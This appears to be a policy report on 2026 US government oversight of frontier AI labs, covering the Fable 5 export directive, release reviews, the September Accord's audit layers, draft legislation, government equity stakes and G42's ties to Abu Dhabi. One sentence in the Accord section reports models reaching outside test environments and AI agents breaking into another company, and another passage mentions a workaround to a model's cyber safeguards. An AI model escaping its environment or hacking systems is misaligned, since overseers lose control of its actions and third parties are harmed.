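At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing an export restriction. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so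 it switched off both models for everyone worldwide.

The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that law, Commerce can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but it had never before applied one to every foreigner.

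The Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded Commerce's powers, but its legal position would have been weaker than in the Pentagon case. In that case, it won an injunction 17 days after suing, which is about as long as it took to negotiate an end to the Fable 5 order.

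Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Officials blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but its comparison with weaker models is specific, and the government published no evidence against it.

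On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to proactively find and fix security problems, and to contribute to standards for later models. It separately promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to work beside their evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

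### OpenAI and the permission that officially did not exist

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began the release on 26 June with about 20 companies. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but could not explain how the White House decided.

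CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

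Both statements can be legally accurate. Anthropic needed a licence because Commerce had ordered it to get one, while OpenAI had received only a request. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it said that a staggered release was not its preferred way to launch a model, so its consent is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse. Sam Altman nonetheless called the process "very productive". Google said on 21 July that it too had given the government early access to a new cybersecurity model.

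### The September Accord

Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached outside their test environments, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. These incidents were far more serious than the flaw for which the government had taken Fable 5 offline. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). If each crisis increased government control, the incidents should have led to a stricter version of the June process instead.

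The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which host many of the leading models, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control, each meant to check the ones before it:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts by models to hack other systems.
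2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This structure resembles the way large companies check their accounts. It could catch a manager who hides a problem from the board, but it is less useful if the board wants to release a risky model. None of the four layers gives the government a veto, and the Accord has no penalties. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves.

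Supporters and critics of stronger rules could both sign because the text leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The companies also had influence over the government. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), though this does not show why the White House chose self-regulation.

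The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that officials and the six companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had completed any assessment.

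Some of the officials supervising this timetable come from the national security state. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one vice chair is Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic. For now they can ask the companies about their progress, but the Accord gives them no power to reject an audit or delay a model's release.

### Anthropic's alternative: make the government go to court

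In its June statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by law. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill set a much higher bar for government action than the one Anthropic had faced in June.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and to do so it would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to be of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

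The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

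If this draft procedure had replaced Commerce's export powers in June, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online. Officials would have had to show that the flaw threatened an imminent disaster, and Anthropic argued that much weaker models could do the same things. The recall may have been unnecessary, but the same procedure could also keep a dangerous model online. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling a $100 billion cyberattack in the next two years. The expected damage is $5 billion, yet Commerce could lose because it cannot show that an attack is imminent.

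Hashim compares Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluations, but Anthropic's draft has no licences or standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves and take payment from the labs. Anthropic defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies". After the criticism, it promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. Its head of federal affairs admitted that this part was "not precise enough".

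### Early merger or unfinished regulation?

| Step in 2026 | Who could say no | Authority | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic; the White House informally | Anthropic's own rights over its model | No formal process |
| CAISI agreements, May | The lab | Voluntary agreement | None needed, because CAISI had no veto |
| Executive order, 2 June | The lab | Voluntary framework | No enforceable right to contest the NSA's classification |
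| Fable 5 directive, 12 June | Commerce | Probably the 2018 export-control law | Very limited court review; Anthropic negotiated |
| GPT-5.6, June–July | OpenAI formally; the White House in practice | A government request | No formal process |
| Accord, 29 September | The company and its board | Voluntary pledge | None needed, because the government had no veto |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal court, at Commerce's request | A new law, if Congress passed it | A judge decides before any block |

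None of these steps meets the decision-rights test for a merger. The Fable 5 directive gave the government a binding say over release for only 18 days, and it did not give officials their own copy of the model to use as they liked. The reviews could still be seen as an early stage of merger if the government was taking more control each time. The Cairo Review similarly suggests that soft nationalization may advance through "ad hoc crisis response", and it expected the Fable 5 affair to strengthen the case for mandatory reporting and more formal review.

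The Accord is good evidence against steady movement in that direction. After a worse set of incidents, the White House asked for less control over releases than it had exercised in June. It did so even though a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The June memorandum on military AI had tightened control over models the armed forces already used, so the government could want firm control of military systems without wanting to manage every public launch.

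Most of what officials did in June and July also fits ordinary safety regulation. They identified a risk, asked for tests and lifted the restrictions once the company had improved its safeguards. Even Anthropic's promise of computing power resembles the fees drug makers pay towards the review of their medicines. But the process lacked the published standards, equal treatment of competitors and workable appeal that would have made it fair and predictable. Congress was considering ways to provide some of these. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a Senate bill being drafted by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune was the only one with a realistic chance of passing before 2027.

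The NSA's role fits this reading least well. The agency decides which models the June order covers and also uses such models to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. A drug regulator has no comparable use for the medicines it reviews. If the unpublished framework lets the NSA use a new model for its own operations during the 30 days of access, the review gives the state an intelligence advantage as well as a safety check. If the framework allows only testing, the review is much closer to ordinary regulation.

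The Accord is also a poor guide to what the government would do in an emergency, because it left Commerce's export powers unchanged. Officials could send another lab the same kind of letter at any time, and a lab planning a launch has to consider that even if nobody in the White House has asked it to wait.

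## Government shareholdings and joint projects in the United States

The release reviews of 2026 did not change who owned the labs, but the Trump administration had been taking shares in companies in other industries since the summer of 2025. By July 2026 it had made about 30 such deals, with companies ranging from the chipmaker Intel to obscure rare-earth start-ups, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*. The terms of those deals are the best available guide to what a government stake in OpenAI or Anthropic might include.

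### What a shareholding adds to control

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote in electing its directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. A shareholder with 5% of the votes can rarely decide who is elected. At Google and Meta, 5% of the shares might not bring 5% of the votes, because the founders hold special shares with ten votes each.

The special terms attached to a stake therefore often matter more than its size. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists terms that federal agencies can obtain when they invest in mining companies, including the right to veto a merger, a stock market listing or heavy borrowing, and the right to choose one or two directors. An agency can also appoint an observer, who attends board meetings without voting. Even an observer could be valuable to the government at a frontier lab, because the board may discuss a training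 run months before any government tester sees the model.

Ownership also gives the government a financial interest in a company it is supposed to regulate. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions export controls as one source of conflict. If the government had owned 5% of Anthropic in June 2026, the Commerce Department could have reduced the value of the government's own shares by forcing Fable 5 offline, so officials might have hesitated. If the government had owned part of OpenAI instead, they might have been too willing to act against Anthropic. Equal stakes in every leading lab would remove the temptation to favour one, but the government would still have a reason to be lenient with all of them.

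A similar conflict already exists with chips. The government lets Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for part of the revenue, so a decision that could strengthen Chinese AI labs also earns the government money.

### Intel: a large stake with few powers

The government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already awarded to the company. Under an agreement of 22 August 2025, described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would pay Intel $8.87 billion. About $5.7 billion was unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and the other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. In return Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares, which Bloomberg Law's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) puts at 9.9% of the company. The average price of $20.47 a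 share was below the market price.

The Commerce Department got no seat on Intel's board and must normally vote its shares the way the board recommends. But it can vote as it likes on anything that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. If the government held shares in an AI lab on the same terms and other shareholders proposed a ban on military work, it could vote against the ban even if the lab's board supported it.

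The department also received warrants, which are rights to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips, drops below 51% within five years. The other shareholders would then own a smaller part of Intel, which gives the company a reason to keep its factories, although no official can forbid a sale.

In one respect the deal reduced the government's control. Intel's second *Form 8-K* (2025) reports that on 27 August the two sides removed most of the conditions on the grants. Intel no longer had to reach project milestones before it got paid, or share the cash from especially profitable projects. Commerce could previously hold back money if a factory fell behind schedule, but as a shareholder it had already paid most of the money and had promised to vote with the board.

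It is still unclear whether the deal was legal. The government never stated an explicit legal basis for converting the grants into shares, according to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals*. A shareholder sued in April 2026, and Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists the case as a challenge to an agency decision. The Council on Foreign Relations article welcomes the lawsuit and argues that Congress has given only a few agencies the power to buy equity. Intel had warned investors that a court or Congress might later find the deal void.

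Stan (2026), in *'Rejection will have consequences'*, also describes court documents from the case in which the Commerce Department treated the stake in Intel as a demand rather than a starting point for negotiation. Intel's lawyers dispute the plaintiff's account, and a judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. If the plaintiff's account is right, a lab that accepts public money on one set of terms cannot be sure those terms will last.

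### MP Materials: consent rights and guaranteed sales

MP Materials operates the only rare-earth mine in the United States. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of the company's preferred stock, convertible into ordinary shares, and obtained a ten-year right to buy more shares at $30.03 each. Mason, Sainz and colleagues calculate in *Inside the MP Materials Deal* that the preferred stock and the right to buy more shares together represent 15% of the company. This makes the Pentagon its largest shareholder.

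The Pentagon also lent MP $150 million and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product, reportedly twice the Chinese market price. It also promised buyers for all the magnets from MP's planned factory for ten years. These guarantees may give the Pentagon more influence than its shares do, since MP would take a large risk by offending the customer that had promised to support its revenue.

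In exchange, MP needs the Pentagon's consent to nominate a foreign citizen to its board or to make certain share and asset deals. It must also stop selling to certain foreign customers. At a frontier lab, similar terms would limit who could run the company and who could use its models.

The main legal basis was a part of the Defense Production Act that lets the president finance production needed for national defence. MP warned its investors about this "unconventional use" of the Act. The Pentagon was using the Act to offer a company money, unlike in Hegseth's threat against Anthropic.

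### US Steel: a veto that cost nothing

The government got its strongest powers over US Steel, and paid nothing for them. When Japan's Nippon Steel wanted to buy the company for nearly $15 billion, the deal had to pass a national security review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies. President Biden blocked it. In June 2025 Trump allowed the purchase on the condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, as set out in the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*.

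As part of that agreement, US Steel issued the government a "golden share", which carries vetoes but no dividends. According to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), the government can use it to block cuts to the promised investment, a move of the headquarters, transfers of production or jobs abroad, and some plant closures. The government can also appoint and remove one director.

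In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told US Steel's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan.

US Steel's charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump" or his designee while he is president, according to Spotlight PA's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025). Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold that power. Friedman and colleagues had described the government's board seat as an independent director's. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump gave the seat to a Commerce Department lawyer for as long as the lawyer remains a government employee.

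### Stargate and the Genesis Mission

Stargate is a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI, although Trump's announcement of it at the White House on 21 January 2025 made it look like a government project. The companies behind it said they would invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion. The initial investors were SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor; OpenAI; the cloud company Oracle; and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman.

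The announcement included no federal money or government shareholding. Trump instead promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. Data centres can't run without power, so this help could be very valuable, and officials who can speed up approvals can usually delay them too. But it gives the government no say over which models OpenAI trains once the data centres are built.

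Stargate also soon became a name for separate contracts. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under that name. The companies that finance, build and supply these sites can influence OpenAI's plans more directly than the government can, because they can sue if OpenAI fails to pay.

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform that researchers can use to train and run models. Long (2025) reports in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* that representatives of 24 technology companies met officials on 18 December, and that the companies signed memorandums of understanding at the end of the meeting.

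OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed, along with chipmakers, cloud companies and the XPRIZE foundation. Meta was not on the list. According to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission*, the signatories had either answered a request for information or already had projects with the department or its laboratories. A memorandum of this kind normally records an intention to work together and leaves money and obligations to later contracts.

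Genesis is therefore state-directed, but the state is directing its own laboratories, and the AI labs that signed still choose their own training runs and releases. The programme could matter more later, because it is building up what a government laboratory would need to train a frontier model itself. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a computer with 100,000 Nvidia chips for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. That winter it also asked industry about "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". If the department trained a frontier model on its own machines with staff borrowed from the AI labs, it would hold most of the decision rights from the start.

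### Proposals for public ownership of the labs

On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" that would make people partners with AI companies. He expected to meet "all the big" developers the following week. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports of a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to a fund, which could use the returns to pay dividends to American households. On 22 June *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump was still pursuing stakes.

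According to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026), talks on the proposed stake were still at an early stage in early July, and the plan might need an act of Congress. It was also unclear whether officials would ask for a golden share like the one in US Steel.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may see offering the government shares worth tens of billions of dollars as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If the government paid households a dividend from AI profits, it would have to justify to voters any new safety rule that reduced the dividend.

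Trump said that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on the economics. They differed much more on control, because Sanders wanted a fund whose half of the votes would let it block any candidate for a lab's board. Sanders's plan would come close to a merger if officials used those votes to direct training and also obtained the models for the government's own use.

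The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would go further, but only if OpenAI and Anthropic failed as businesses. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they propose splitting each company in two. Research and product development would go to public bodies similar to the national laboratories, under closer oversight by Congress. The data centres would become regulated utilities, like water or electricity suppliers, with local or regional owners. Models would be open, free of advertising influence and trained only on properly licensed data.

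Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose paying researchers on civil service scales and letting anyone who objects leave. This policy would probably be ruinous while private labs were still competing for staff. It is more plausible in the situation they describe, in which investors have lost faith in the industry and researchers have fewer well-paid jobs to leave for. But Google could keep funding AI research from its other businesses, so the best researchers might still have somewhere to go.

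In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models and draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill would require officials only to study a takeover.

By early December 2026, no agreement to give the government shares in a frontier lab had become public. The Accord that the labs signed with Trump in September was about safety checks. The clearest opportunity to change the law was the renewal of the Defense Production Act, which Congress had to complete by 30 September. In July, Congress was considering giving the president explicit power in the act to take equity stakes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

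### What 5% or 51% of a lab would cost

A funding round in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Deutscher's July figures imply a value of $965 billion for Anthropic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| Cost of 5% | $42.6 billion | $48.3 billion |
| Cost of 51% | $434.5 billion | $492.2 billion |

A majority stake in OpenAI alone would cost more than twice the federal government's entire research and development portfolio, which Schneier and Nathan Sanders put at $200 billion. Owners might also demand a premium for giving up control.

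The table's figures are also for purchases of existing shares, so the money would go to the shareholders and the lab would get none of it for chips or research. If the government bought new shares from OpenAI instead, a 51% stake would cost about $887 billion, which is more than the whole company was worth beforehand, because the payment itself would raise OpenAI's value to about $1,739 billion.

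Even a majority of the ordinary shares might not give a government control of a lab. OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors after the reorganisation of October 2025, and Anthropic had given a trust the power to elect most of its board. A government that wanted to choose these labs' leaders would have to change those arrangements, and it might not need the shares if it could do so.

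Even if the government seized a lab, it would have to pay for it, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts usually measure that compensation by the property's market value at the time. The president also needs legal authority for a seizure. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without it.

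Taking only the model weights might be cheaper. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay. But it found no taking where a company had submitted data in exchange for permission to sell its product, knowing how the government could use the data. Congress might therefore try to require labs to hand over a copy of their weights as a condition of a licence. The Court read this exception more narrowly in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), saying that selling ordinary farm produce was not a special benefit that the government could trade for property. A lab would surely argue the same about selling software.

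Compensation would be lowest for a lab that was about to fail. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG as part of an $85 billion rescue. When a large shareholder sued, the trial judge found that the government had exceeded its powers but awarded no damages, because AIG's shares would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court later overturned the finding against the government, ruling that only AIG could bring the claim. A market collapse like the one Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine would thus make nationalization much cheaper as well as easier to justify.

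### Which deals moved decision rights

Only the MP Materials and US Steel deals clearly gave the government a say in decisions that the companies used to make alone, and neither company develops AI models.

| Deal or proposal | Money | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.9 billion in existing awards became shares | Almost none; Commerce gave up most of its grant conditions |
| MP Materials | $400 million in stock, a loan and guaranteed sales | Consent over foreign directors and some transactions; limits on customers |
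| US Steel | None | Vetoes over plants, jobs and headquarters; one director |
| Stargate | Private | None |
| Genesis Mission | Public money for the government's own laboratories | None over the companies |
| OpenAI's 5% proposal | Shares worth about $43 billion from OpenAI | None reported |
| Bernie Sanders's plan | Half of the largest companies' stock | Half the votes, and board seats |

The price of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives the government. The Intel stake was by far the largest of the three completed deals and gave the government the least control. The US Steel deal would therefore be the most useful model for officials who wanted to control a lab. They could ask for a golden share with a veto over public releases, the sale of the company or the transfer of weights abroad, and leave all the profits to the existing owners. This would make permanent the kind of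 power the government held over Fable 5 for 18 days. It would not amount to a merger unless the government also gained power of its own over the lab's models.

The government could demand a golden share in US Steel because Nippon Steel needed government permission to buy the company. An American lab does not need permission to train a model or sell it at home, so officials would have to wait until the lab needed something else from them, such as approval for a large foreign investment, an export licence or a rescue. OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake could start such a negotiation. If Congress has to pass a law to accept the shares, it could also decide whether they carry voting or veto rights.

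## G42 and the ruling family of Abu Dhabi

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, G42, so the state did not have to bargain for shares or vetoes in one. G42 is a group of AI, cloud and data companies. Tahnoon has been national security adviser since 2016 and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since 2023. His brother, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the ruler of Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven monarchies, and the president of the federation.

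### Who owns and runs G42

G42 started in 2018 under Tahnoon's Royal Group, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*, and Tahnoon is still its controlling shareholder. The company rarely discloses the value of investments in its shares, so outsiders can't easily work out how much he owns. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, took a stake in 2020 in exchange for two technology companies. Two American companies hold minority stakes. The investment firm Silver Lake put in $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft put in $1.5 billion in 2024.

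The Abu Dhabi Media Office names six directors besides Tahnoon. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Egon Durban of Silver Lake represent the American investors. Two others hold senior state jobs. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala, and Silver Lake lists Jassem Al Zaabi as chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department. The other two are Peng Xiao, who is G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman.

Tahnoon also controls much of the state's money. In 2023 he took charge of the $1 trillion Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s crypto venture, WSJ says*. In 2024 the government created MGX, a state-owned company that invests in AI, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners and Tahnoon as chairman.

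| Body | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | AI, cloud and data services | Tahnoon is chairman and controlling shareholder |
| MGX | Invests in AI companies and data centres | The Abu Dhabi government owns it; Tahnoon is chairman |
| Mubadala | Sovereign wealth fund | The Abu Dhabi government owns it; another brother, Sheikh Mansour, is chairman |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | Sovereign wealth fund | The Abu Dhabi government owns it; Tahnoon is in charge |
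| Khazna | Data centres | G42 holds the majority; MGX and Silver Lake hold minority stakes |

The same few people are often on both sides of a deal. MEED reports that an Emirati telecoms group sold its 40% stake in Khazna for $2.2 billion, after which MGX and Silver Lake became minority shareholders. Tahnoon therefore chairs both Khazna's majority owner and one of its minority shareholders, MGX.

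### What G42 does

G42 is more important as an owner of data centres and a supplier of AI to the government than as a developer of models. It is not a frontier lab. Its best-known model, Jais, works in Arabic and English. A G42 unit launched it in 2023 with an Abu Dhabi university and the American chipmaker Cerebras.

G42 also handles some of the country's most sensitive data. Its health company, M42, has more than 480 clinics in 26 countries. G42 worked with the Chinese company BGI on a genetic dataset covering much of the UAE's population, and its cloud company, Core42, is building a computing system for the financial sector with the central bank. Other subsidiaries sell cybersecurity, satellite services and data analysis for public safety. Because G42's chairman is also the national security adviser, a patient worried that the security services could read their records would have little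 reassurance, though none of this proves that the services can.

The best-known allegation of surveillance concerns ToTok, a messaging and calling app. The New York Times reported in December 2019 that the Emirati government was using the app to spy on users, and that G42 was the app's only registered shareholder. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores. One of its creators defended it and denied knowing of links between the people behind it and Emirati intelligence.

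### From Chinese suppliers to American ones

G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies. It ran vaccine trials with Sinopharm, used Huawei equipment and had a stake worth about $100 million in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. After The New York Times reported in November 2023 that these ties worried US officials, G42 promised to phase out its Huawei equipment. In January 2024 a House committee asked for export controls on the company, and the next month G42 said it had sold its investments in China.

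Microsoft announced its investment two months later. Smith joined the board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies gave the US and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and responsible use. Members of the House committee still wanted the US government to review G42's foreign ties, and the companies later added more oversight to the deal. Microsoft thus partly supervised G42 on Washington's behalf, although it also had a commercial reason to keep the partnership going.

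In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments agreed to cooperate on AI and announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. A week later G42 announced Stargate UAE, a project on the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. It is separate from the Stargate data centres that OpenAI and its partners are building in the United States.

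The chips arrived more slowly than announced. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed exports to G42 equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, these would use about 70 megawatts, or less than 2% of the campus's planned capacity.

### The licence terms of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes many close US allies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

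- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, which also gain easier access to some military equipment.
- G42 and Core42, for AI chips and servers only.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list.

The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department extends it. To keep it, they must either "become U.S. companies" by then or apply for approval. The rule does not specify what becoming a US company involves. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. If Tahnoon kept control after such a sale, the UAE's national security adviser would control a company that Washington treated as American.

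MGX still needs licences, but the department intends to review applications involving MGX favourably. The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) cautions that the rule is narrower than press reports suggested. Much of the rule widens access to licence exceptions, which have their own conditions.

The rule also treats G42 as separate from the Emirati state. If G42's permission expired, government agencies could still import chips, but they could not let G42 use them. Tahnoon would lose access to the chips as G42's chairman, but the government he serves would keep it. Enforcing this distinction would depend heavily on Emirati cooperation, because American inspectors would have to find out who was using computers inside Emirati government buildings.

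Critics in Congress focused on China. In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the UAE, unlike every other country with its new status, belongs to none of the four international export-control groups. She also cited press reports that officials had overruled warnings from Commerce Department staff, and that US intelligence had intercepted communications showing China wanted to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology.

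Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate". The headline of Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, gives the company's view. Warren's letter did overstate the change on one point. It describes G42 as receiving licence-free access to other sensitive technology as well as chips, but G42's own permission covers only advanced computing.

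### The Trump family's crypto company

Tahnoon also has a business connection to the American president. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, two of Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family partly owns, for $500 million. Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*, reports that both lieutenants held top positions at G42 and that another senior G42 executive was advising World Liberty.

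The Wall Street Journal made the deal public a year later. Of the first $250 million, $187 million went to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million was due to go to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026).

MGX brought World Liberty more business by using the company's digital dollar, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). A company that issues a digital dollar normally invests the real dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in use. The Block, citing another Wall Street Journal report, said in August 2026 that Tahnoon and his co-investors also held 49% of the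 holding company for World Liberty's planned bank (*UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture*, 2026).

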